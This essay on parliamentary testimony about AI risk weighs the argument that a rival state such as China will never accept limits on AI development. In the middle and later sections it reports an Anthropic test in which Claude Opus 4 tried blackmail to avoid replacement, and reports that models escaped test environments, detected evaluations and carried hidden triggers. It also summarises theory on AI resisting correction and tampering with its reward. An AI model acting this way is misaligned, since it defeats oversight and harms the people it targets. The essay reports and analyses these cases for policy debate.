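# Parliamentary testimony on AI risk and the objection that a rival state will never agree to limits

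## What the objection claims and how it reaches parliaments

The rival-state objection is the argument that a country gains nothing, or harms itself, by limiting its own development of artificial intelligence (AI), because a rival country will not limit its own. Legislators raise it when witnesses ask them to restrict the most powerful AI systems, and they usually have China in mind. Members have put versions of the argument to witnesses in London since at least January 2023, and it has since become common in Ottawa and Washington.

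On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the AI safety research firm Conjecture, testified before the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Leahy also advises ControlAI, a non-profit that presses lawmakers to limit advanced AI, and Alfour helped found it. Leahy asked Canada to prevent the development of superintelligent AI on its soil and to begin negotiating an international ban. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative member from Quebec, then asked Alfour in French whether other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed down, leaving Canada to suffer the consequences. According to the translation in the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), Hardy said that when one country builds and another does not, "it triggers a mad rush for all countries."

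Hardy had nearly used up his six minutes, and the chair, John Brassard, gave Alfour 20 seconds or less to reply. Alfour said he heard three separate concerns in the question. He had time to address only one, arguing that stopping would not hurt Canada because no country can control a superintelligence and any country that builds one endangers its own security. Brassard then cut him off and called the next member.

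Two members raised the matter again within the hour. Michael Barrett, another Conservative, asked what would happen if Canada signed treaties with many countries but Russia or China stayed out. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, said he hoped for an international agreement but was not very optimistic about getting one.

### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist, though several companies say they aim to build it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a British minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people still debate how to define it and whether anyone can achieve it, according to *Superintelligent AI* (2026) in Hansard, the official report of UK parliamentary debates.

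Witnesses have defined AI that surpasses humans in different ways. Leahy told the Canadian committee that superintelligence is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and can act beyond human oversight and control. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, gave British MPs a definition of "superhuman" AI in 2023 that covered only capability, saying it could do pretty much any task better than people can. The difference matters to the objection. If "superintelligence" means, in part, AI that nobody can be sure of controlling, then by definition nobody can win a race to build it. Under Cohen's definition, anyone making that argument still has to show that the builder would lose control.

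Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Cohen told the MPs that this might happen because developers train AI over the long term much as people train animals, by rewarding behaviour they like. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer has to obey anyone to get treats, and a bear in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force. On Cohen's account, a system capable of intervening in its own feedback would do so, and would then use as much energy as it could to secure its control of that feedback, leaving none for people. He limited the warning to systems that plan over long periods, as opposed to those that only predict, and thought that regulators could tell the two apart. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, opening a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, quoted a similar concern from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security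 service, about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026).

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, so proposals for limits often start with buildings and hardware.

Unilateral restraint is a limit that a state puts on itself without a matching commitment from its rival. Conditional restraint binds a state only if the rival accepts and keeps a matching limit. Alfour's opening statement proposed both. He wanted every country to halt superintelligence programmes at home whatever the others did, arguing that each would benefit from halting. For data centres and hacking ability, which also have ordinary economic or military uses, he wanted international agreements, because he said no country should be disadvantaged by restrictions "while others forge ahead."

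### Four claims in one objection

Legislators who raise the objection usually treat four claims as one: the rival will not agree to limits; if it agrees, it will cheat; stopping development at home will not stop the technology; and coming second is worse than the risk of building the technology. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

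The claim that a rival will never agree is a prediction about a government's choice. Its leaders' speeches are weak evidence, since a speech commits a government to little. UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2026) includes a Lords question of 22 July 2026 that cited the Chinese president's call for "extensive international cooperation" on AI, but a government can make such a call and still refuse every specific limit. Better evidence would be rules that the rival already enforces on its own companies despite some disadvantage to itself, or its response to a concrete offer. Some people who want a halt concede part of the claim for now. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, reminded the Canadian committee that the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had testified a week earlier that a global shutdown was not politically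 feasible at present.

Cheating raises the more technical question of whether other parties could detect a violation, and how far a violator could get before they did. The relevant facts are the size of data centres, the supply of chips, how much progress a small hidden site could make, and how inspectors fared under earlier treaties. Leahy told the committee that a kind of luck had helped nuclear controls, because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build and visible from space. He thought data centres offer some of the same advantages. An openly released model does not, because it is a computer file that anybody can copy.

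Whether the claim that stopping at home changes nothing holds for a country depends on its share of the world's compute and research talent, and on how much developers elsewhere rely on its chips and published work. Sari observed that most of the systems Canadians use come from outside Canada, which suggests the claim is close to true for Canada. It is much less obvious for the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

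The last part of the objection is a comparison between coming second and building the AI. It requires estimates of how badly a country would fare under a rival with superior AI and how likely its own developers are to lose control of what they build, particularly if they rush. Military studies bear on the first estimate, and technical research on controlling AI bears on the second. The comparison also depends on values, because two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether domination by a foreign power is comparable to extinction.

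These claims do not count equally against every proposal. A state that stops alone is exposed if its stopping changes nothing and second place is very bad. A conditional limit does not expose a state in this way, because it binds nobody until the rival accepts it. If the rival refuses, the state loses little more than the time it spent negotiating, as long as it did not slow down in the meantime. The main danger is that the rival accepts the limit and then cheats, which leaves a state that keeps its word where it would have been had it stopped alone. So a member who answers a treaty proposal by saying that China will never sign has given a reason to expect the proposal to fail, which is a weaker objection than a reason to expect harm from trying.

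### Cohen and Osborne before the Commons, January 2023

British MPs had discussed some of this almost three years before Hardy's question. On 25 January 2023 the Commons Science and Technology Committee began public hearings in its inquiry into AI governance with Cohen and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford. Cohen said that superhuman AI carried a particular risk, "which is that it could kill everyone." Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, doubted that regulation could remove such a danger. The committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records him saying that the rules would have to be global, and that even then nobody would need to follow them.

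Cohen addressed the motive for cheating rather than enforcement. He asked Bell to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact kills everyone when somebody presses it. If everyone understands what the button does, he said, "there is no space race for it." On this argument, no government would break a treaty to win a prize that destroys the winner. Cohen himself said this assumes that the states concerned come to share an understanding of the risk. The assumption matters because a government that believed the label would still race for the button.

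Osborne's evidence showed why governments might believe the objection. Osborne said that the United States, China and the technology companies were in "a massive AI arms race," and told the chair, Greg Clark, who asked whether this was a metaphor, that it was meant literally. AI can control drones and interpret satellite images, and whoever masters a technique first may gain enormous strategic advantages. Osborne still saw some hope, because states had regulated nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades despite a similar strategic temptation.

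Osborne endorsed what Cohen had said, but the two witnesses described different kinds of technology. Nobody should want Cohen's button, while Osborne's military systems are useful to whoever has them and stay useful as they improve. The objection is therefore strong against limits on those systems and weak against a ban on the button, provided that governments can draw a line between the two. Cohen proposed drawing it with rules for artificial agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. He said regulators could base such rules on the design of the algorithms that produce a model, so they would not have to decipher the finished model.

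### Settings and records

Most of the recorded exchanges come from committee hearings, where members question witnesses they have invited. In Ottawa each witness had about five minutes for an opening statement, and each member had five or six minutes for questions and answers. A transcript is therefore poor evidence of what a witness could have said with more time, as Alfour's 20 seconds show. Written submissions partly make up for these limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, gave a five-minute talk to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces the talk and links to his full written testimony.

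Some witnesses testify under oath, as representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 (dpa-AFX, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026). An oath makes a company's statements about its own models and safeguards more credible, but it adds little credibility to a forecast of what Beijing will do, because a witness can sincerely believe the forecast and still be wrong.

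Press reports are no substitute for the transcript. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*, on the January 2023 session, attributes to Osborne a remark about AI outfoxing people geopolitically that the transcript gives to Cohen. It also reports Osborne as saying that AI is a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. In the transcript, Osborne says that *if* everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, *perhaps* states could arrive at similar frameworks. The rival-state objection depends on whether that condition can be met. Transcripts also have limits. Parliament issues some before speakers can correct them, as with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The notice of the January 2023 meeting, also titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), lists a private discussion ten minutes before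 the public evidence began.

In a floor debate, members address one another and a minister replies for the government. The record shows what parties and governments are prepared to defend in public, but members have no witness to question. The speeches are not always independent of one another, so an analogy that appears in several chambers may come from a shared briefing. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Alfour told the Canadian committee that ControlAI had engaged lawmakers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

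Private briefings leave hardly any record, and informal meetings leave a partial one. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), a British cross-party group with no official committee role, met in January 2026. *AI Horizon Scanning* (APPG AI, 2026), the record of that meeting, states that it does not cover every point. The objection's absence from such a record would not show that nobody raised it.

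### From January 2023 to December 2026

The Commons inquiry that began with Cohen and Osborne ran until May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023). While it was under way, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee began taking evidence on the systems behind chatbots in September 2023, in a session recorded in its *Large language models* (2023). In November 2023 the Commons committee questioned Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for that month's AI Safety Summit.

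Parliaments began to treat superintelligence as a separate subject in the winter of 2025–26. The Canadian hearing took place in December, and the Lords then discussed advanced AI and its control four times between 8 January and 3 February. In April, members of a US House subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether in this race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction," the Associated Press reported in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). A Senate Banking Committee hearing in June focused on keeping the US ahead. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that the country must not let China gain a technological edge, IANS reported in *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

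By September 2026, Britain and the United States both had bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the British bill, but the government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to call for binding limits and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's year leading the G20 to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, called for the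 Senate to treat AI development as a national emergency (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

### Leading states and middle powers

In the United States the objection is mostly about losing a lead. Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as saying in the autumn of 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," and President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Both remarks rest on the claim that second place is the worst outcome. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, disputed that claim before the New York City Council. He said that AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend could become a greater threat than China's ambitions, and that the country might be "racing to build" its own adversary.

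Canada and the United Kingdom are middle powers: they have diplomatic weight but not the means to win a race between the largest states. Hardy did not name a rival, and the "other countries" that might overtake Canada include its closest ally. The worry there is that Canada would fall behind economically for no benefit. Lord Leong, replying for the British government in February 2026, spoke of legislating carefully while "keeping the United Kingdom globally competitive" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). But if a middle power's withdrawal would not change who builds superintelligence, neither would its participation, and by staying out it gives up no realistic chance of coming first. It might still lose investment and skilled people. Barrett raised a further concern, that any country without advanced AI of its own may have nothing to defend itself with if a hostile state uses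 such systems against it.

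## The case that restraint is pointless while a rival continues

The fullest statements of the objection come from Washington. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. According to its announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance.

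Seven weeks later, on 25 June, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals only with competition with China, heard three witnesses. Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, opens by describing the choice as "freedom or digital tyranny."

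Nobody at the House hearing proposed banning superintelligence, and members mostly raised the race with China when discussing much smaller measures. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked what would happen if Congress let states keep regulating AI. Beall replied that thousands of state bills would slow the United States in its race with China, though he wanted federal rules in their place. This argument counts far more heavily against a halt than against state rules on deepfakes.

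### What the leader gains

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, told its members that "the country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed with him about technical standards but said she was "all for winning."

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, went further at the House hearing. He compared the contest to the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. If he is right, a delay that leaves a country one month behind could be nearly as bad as one that leaves it ten years behind. Smith, by contrast, told the senators that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly.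 By that measure, a country that delays loses customers, but it can sometimes win them back.

Torres did not explain why a narrow lead would be decisive. The most likely reason came up later, when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could use AI to automate AI research while keeping China from doing the same. A country that uses its AI to build better AI might turn a small lead into a large one. No witness offered evidence on how fast that would happen, or on whether a well-equipped rival would have time to respond.

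The military argument is easier to picture. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, said that China had tested a system called AI Commander that could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, the kind of tool a country would want for an invasion of Taiwan. Mahnken worried instead that Chinese commanders might wrongly believe AI had found them a perfect plan, and so start a war they could not win. It isn't obvious that an American lead in AI would protect anyone from that mistake.

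How much the leader would lose by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, reported that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about six months behind the American frontier at release on some of Anthropic's security tests. Altman told Cruz that the United States was ahead but that China was not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Torres said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024 and the United States about 50. On these figures, a one-year American pause could give China the lead. In his written statement, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) warned that the country could fail "if we take counsel of our fears and slow our momentum" or if it was careless with American data and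 inventions.

But Mahnken also described China as a "fast follower" whose system "feeds on outside innovation such as ours." This weakens the claim that China will carry on regardless, because a slower leader gives a follower less to copy. The blogger thezvi added in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, that if a country speeds up every time a fast follower catches up, the follower will soon match the new speed. The objection therefore holds only if China could keep close to its present pace without American work to draw on. Mahnken expected Chinese developers to improve over time whatever Washington withheld from them. By December 2026, analysts in Global Times' *Absurd questions, political witch hunt* were saying that nothing the United States did would stop China's technological development. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making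 that claim, and its analysts were discussing American pressure on the chip trade, not what would happen if American laboratories stopped publishing and releasing models.

### An authoritarian winner

Clark's case for winning was that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, and that AI from an authoritarian country would carry authoritarianism with it whatever the engineers personally wanted. This case did not depend on the leader's profits or weapons. Mahnken expected the Chinese Communist Party to use AI to tighten its control over Chinese society. The argument is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, people who value free expression should want a democracy to build it, even at some risk of an accident.

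Clark supported this with tests Anthropic had run on DeepSeek's updated R1 model. R1 refused four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two of Anthropic's own models refused 13 and 12. When Anthropic had R1 act as an online content moderator, its judgements followed known Party restrictions, and it also marked down criticism of human rights violations in Saudi Arabia, India and the United States.

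Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and designed the tests, so the comparison needs some caution, but such a large gap in refusals is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone. A larger limitation is that these results concern misuse and censorship. On loss of control, Clark's evidence did not favour either country. He described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail him. Clark said models from every major developer did similar things in tests, and then told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

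He justified the first half of that sentence by saying that American companies study such behaviour, publish what they find and increasingly test their models with the government. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried, and Clark said no. After a further answer about models with hidden triggers, Dunn told him, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Later events have supported Dunn's concern. By September 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. These facts reduce the safety advantage that a democratic winner is supposed to provide,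 though they do not mean that Chinese developers would do better.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, with consequences for everyone however well the United States behaved. Her time ran out, so she asked for written answers. If that danger is real, winning the race protects Americans only if the winner can then stop everyone else from building the same systems, by force or by agreement. The members who spoke of winning did not say how the winner would do this.

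### Hidden work and lasting limits

A limit is also hard to write and enforce because the same AI has civilian and military uses. Clark observed that as developers make AI better at science, it also becomes better at the dangerous parts of science, just as a good biologist is able to make biological weapons. A government that gives up the dangerous ability may also give up some medical benefits, while a rival can describe a weapons programme as research.

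Beall cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in one year despite American export controls. He said Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips through cloud services and download any model American companies released openly. Finished models are also hard to inspect. Clark said it would take one of Anthropic's teams about a month to check a single model for behaviour planted to appear only after a trigger phrase. Someone making the objection can add that the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly broke it.

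On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage," where senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of his company's chips to China. According to Global Times, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Smuggling is good evidence that a government will struggle to enforce controls the other side wants to defeat, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty under which both sides accept inspectors, which nobody has yet tried for AI.

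Cruz was more concerned about what limits would do at home. He said the American and European economies had been almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50 per cent larger. He blamed Europe's rules for much of the gap, though he also credited the shale boom, which is unrelated to software regulation. Clark wrote that without strong controls, AI infrastructure construction could move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. The American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, feared that another country would set the moral rules for military AI, after which "it will be very difficult to pull back."

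These examples make it plausible that an industry, once lost, stays lost for decades. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a pause with an end date or of conditional restraint, though even those could drive away investors and researchers who would not come back when the pause ended. Beall's own example of a limit that lasted too long supports acting earlier. He said that a lax approach to nuclear energy led to an accident, the accident led to excessive regulation, and the country then lost nuclear power when it needed it. He concluded that sensible federal rules now could prevent an overreaction later, and Clark agreed.

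### A lead as bargaining power

Moulton thought domestic rules were not enough. He wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions that could limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes." He also thought the United States had to win first, because it would be "hard to regulate from behind."

The reasoning is that a country that is ahead can bargain by offering to slow down or to sell chips that its rival cannot make. A country that has already stopped has given up those offers and received nothing in return. A rival that expects to lose may also accept a deal that leaves neither side ahead. Trump made a broader version of the claim in Ireland on 13 September 2026, when he said that winning would help address the risks of AI, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

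This argument counts against unilateral restraint but not conditional restraint, and Moulton uses it to support a treaty. It is incomplete, though, until someone specifies how large a lead is enough and when to use it. The leader has the least reason to stop, and the follower may refuse any deal that keeps it in second place, so each side can always find a reason to delay negotiations. Time may also be short. Clark told the committee that it could be possible to build AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

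When Moulton asked which norms should be non-negotiable, Mahnken said the world was "so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop. He advised taking the lead and bringing allies along towards a democratic approach. He later told Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, that he suspected China was not having a parallel conversation about the risks, but he gave no evidence for this.

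### People who doubt the danger

Trump's position hardened in public after 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Trump told reporters in Ireland the next day that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen." On 14 September he telephoned Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and said on the live call that the warnings were a hoax. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he added, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026) reported that he also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He believed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

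Views within his administration have been somewhat more mixed. Trump acknowledged that some regulation was necessary, without giving details, and Vice President JD Vance said he wanted to regulate AI "smartly" while competing with China. The Straits Times reported that officials who wanted stronger safety measures disagreed with others who thought regulation would stifle innovation. The Associated Press reported that in December, with Democrats about to take control of Congress, Trump was still resisting anything that could hinder the industry.

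People who think the danger is imaginary would see no reason to join a ban even if Beijing signed one tomorrow. Competition with China makes speed more urgent to them, but it isn't their underlying reason for wanting it. Evidence about Chinese intentions or inspections therefore won't persuade them. Evidence about AI itself could, including experiments, incidents, and forecasts that turn out to be right.

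David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's proposal an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to protect established firms from newer ones. He said that any company frightened by its own models was free to slow down alone. But a company that does so may lose to one that does not, which is the same weakness Trump sees in American restraint. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo described the race towards superintelligence as one between Anthropic and OpenAI. A single American law could bind at least those two companies. Amodei had said that regulation covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily."

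### People who accept the danger and would still race

In June 2025 Clark said both that the technology could act against its makers' intentions and that America had to build it first. He called winning "necessary, but not sufficient." Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat and the committee's ranking member, showed a film clip about a rogue AI army and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. In the same speech he warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate human-level AI and that "we cannot let this happen." People who think this way see the danger as a further reason to win, because they expect the rival to be more careless.

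Johnson asked whether a country can race and be careful at once. He thought safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark disagreed, comparing AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. He said he saw no trade-off "so far." Mahnken answered "Absolutely" when asked whether too much weight on safety could reduce speed.

Clark's comparison works for safety that customers pay for, such as a model that follows instructions reliably. It does not cover pausing a model's training for six months because nobody understands its behaviour. No customer pays for that pause, and a developer in a race cannot spare the time. Altman had shown how little delay the industry would accept when he told senators in May 2025 that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" and that he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

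By September 2026 both companies had shifted their positions. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and he wanted negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing development and that he hoped its rivals would do the same. Both positions were conditional, and neither man was offering to let China take the lead. Still, they suggest that it is harder to keep accepting the danger and racing anyway as the danger gets closer. Before abandoning that position entirely, people who take it would need to know whether China would agree to limits, whether anyone could detect cheating, and whether racing remains the better choice if the first to finish may lose control.

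### Beall's two races

Beall told the House committee that the United States was in two races with China. One is for commercial dominance, a term he used to include military and geopolitical advantage, and he called it the old game of great-power politics "played with new pieces." The other is towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time." He said that any nation, especially a hostile one, could cause a crisis if it built superintelligence today.

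His written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, was blunter than his speech. It said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that "we may need a treaty" to keep competition from ending in mutual destruction. In the speech, he left out both phrases and proposed considering a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Both versions made any deal depend on verification.

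Beall barely challenged the objection as it applies to the commercial race, where the leader gains real and lasting advantages and where he himself recommended "deregulation and acceleration." On the superintelligence race, he came close to Cohen's argument about the button on Mars, because he did not think coming first was a prize. Torres, at the same hearing, thought it was the greatest prize of the century. They disagreed about whether the builder of a superintelligence could control it, which no fact about China can settle.

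The rest of the objection still holds, even in the superintelligence race. China might refuse to stop, or agree and cheat. If superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, an American halt removes one source of the danger but leaves the Chinese one. Beall's argument therefore gives Washington a strong reason to seek an agreement, but no assurance of getting one.

Like Cohen's argument, it depends on drawing a line, in this case between the commercial race and the race to superintelligence, which use the same chips, data centres and researchers. Deregulation meant to win the commercial race could bring superintelligence sooner. When Moran asked for a red line, Beall put it at the point where an AI system can take over its own development and build its successors. That point may be close. Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading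 companies, and that there was about a 50 per cent chance they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo's main proposal would limit the share of compute that AI companies use for AI research and development. Citing recent estimates, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their compute this way, and he suggested cutting the share to roughly 10 per cent. The rest could go to safety research and serving customers, so American companies could keep competing commercially while they slowed their approach to superintelligence. A Chinese laboratory that did not follow the rule could still put half of its compute into AI research.

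## The case that a rival would accept a ban for its own safety

Witnesses who seek a ban reply that such a laboratory would endanger China as much as anyone else. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the state that builds one gets neither a weapon nor a lead. A government that understands this should want a treaty for its own sake, because it has no reason to build the technology and good reason to stop others from building it. At the December 2025 hearing in Ottawa, Leahy told Linda Lapointe, a Liberal member, "There is no winning, ultimately, if superintelligence is built," according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He added that it made no difference who built it.

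Six witnesses made some form of this case to the Canadian ethics committee between 26 November 2025 and 26 January 2026. Leahy, Alfour and Andrea Miotti had ties to ControlAI, which Miotti runs, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence. The other three were Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada; and Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and testified in a personal capacity.

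Their reasoning resembles Cohen's about the button on Mars but adds a treaty. Even if every government knew what the button did, they would still have reason to want a treaty, because none could be sure that its rivals knew. Adler told the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that countries need some source of trust so they don't have to worry about rivals undercutting them. He therefore asked for verifiable agreements and independent auditors.

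### Why the builder would lose control

Bourgon gave the committee the most technical account of why a builder would lose control. Developers grow a modern AI model by training a very large network with enormous amounts of computation, rather than writing it line by line, and they have little insight into what goes on inside it. According to Bourgon, they also have no reliable way to give it the goals they want.

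He then described what researchers call convergent instrumental drives. An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents people from changing the goal. A capable enough system may therefore pursue all three even though nobody trained it to. Bourgon said this was only theory ten years ago, but that such behaviour had since begun to appear in test environments, usually in clumsy forms that were easy to spot.

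It may not stay easy to spot. Bourgon said that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. Adler compared this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and cut their emissions until it was over.

This is reasonable evidence that nobody could control a superintelligence today. It does not show that nobody ever will, and Bourgon did not claim that. He predicted disaster if the world kept racing with "anything like today's techniques and understanding," and his institute's model agreement would prevent superintelligence only until people can create it safely. A government could accept all of this and still hope that its own scientists will solve the problem first. It would want a ban now only if it believed that they probably won't solve it in time.

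### The Statement on Superintelligence

The hearings followed a public campaign to ban the development of superintelligence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among those who called for the ban on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want governments to prohibit its development until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public clearly supports it. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, eventually counted more than 71,000 signatures.

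The list has an unusual political range. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hardin also quotes Beall, whose support fits his view that the race to superintelligence is separate from the commercial one. The institute's poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

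None of this answers the rival-state objection. The Statement has two conditions for lifting the prohibition, and neither concerns what other countries do. It does not specify which governments should act or whether one should wait for another, so both supporters of unilateral restraint and people who would accept only a treaty that included China could sign it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

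Thériault, who had proposed the committee's study, told Bourgon that reading the Statement "blew me away." He seems to have mixed it up with a 2023 statement, which contains the sentence he paraphrased about treating extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, which did not call for a halt to AI development, and their companies kept building AI.

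### Getting Washington and Beijing to sign

When Barrett asked whether the world needed a moratorium, Bourgon conceded part of the objection before anyone pressed him on it. He called the problem a very challenging one of coordination. If some actors think the risk is too great, he said, "their slowing down does not really help avert anyone else building" a dangerous system. Hardy made a similar point five days later. Bourgon concluded that countries should therefore agree on which frontiers they will not push.

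He did not expect them to agree soon. He told the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that "we certainly don't have the political will" for a halt, and asked governments to build the capacity for one in the meantime. He called this capacity an off-switch, though he admitted the name was misleading because it would not shut down all AI. It would consist of the technical means, institutions and laws that states would need to agree on, verify and enforce a halt if they later wanted one. When Lapointe asked where the talks should start, he mentioned the United Nations and the OECD and left the choice to people who know diplomacy.

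The off-switch is easier to defend against the objection than an immediate halt, because a country that builds it has not yet given anything up. But it leaves the hardest part for later. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for governments to use "if they recognized the dangers," and building an off-switch does not help them recognize those dangers.

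Tessari L'Allié thought a crisis might persuade the United States and China to accept limits. He wanted Canada to lay the groundwork for a treaty they might sign "when the crisis hits and they realize they have no alternative." Global environmental agreements had taken decades, he said, so governments should draft this one before they need it. He thought the Trump administration was unlikely to lead the talks, but he expected that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would eventually have to work together because both would otherwise lose.

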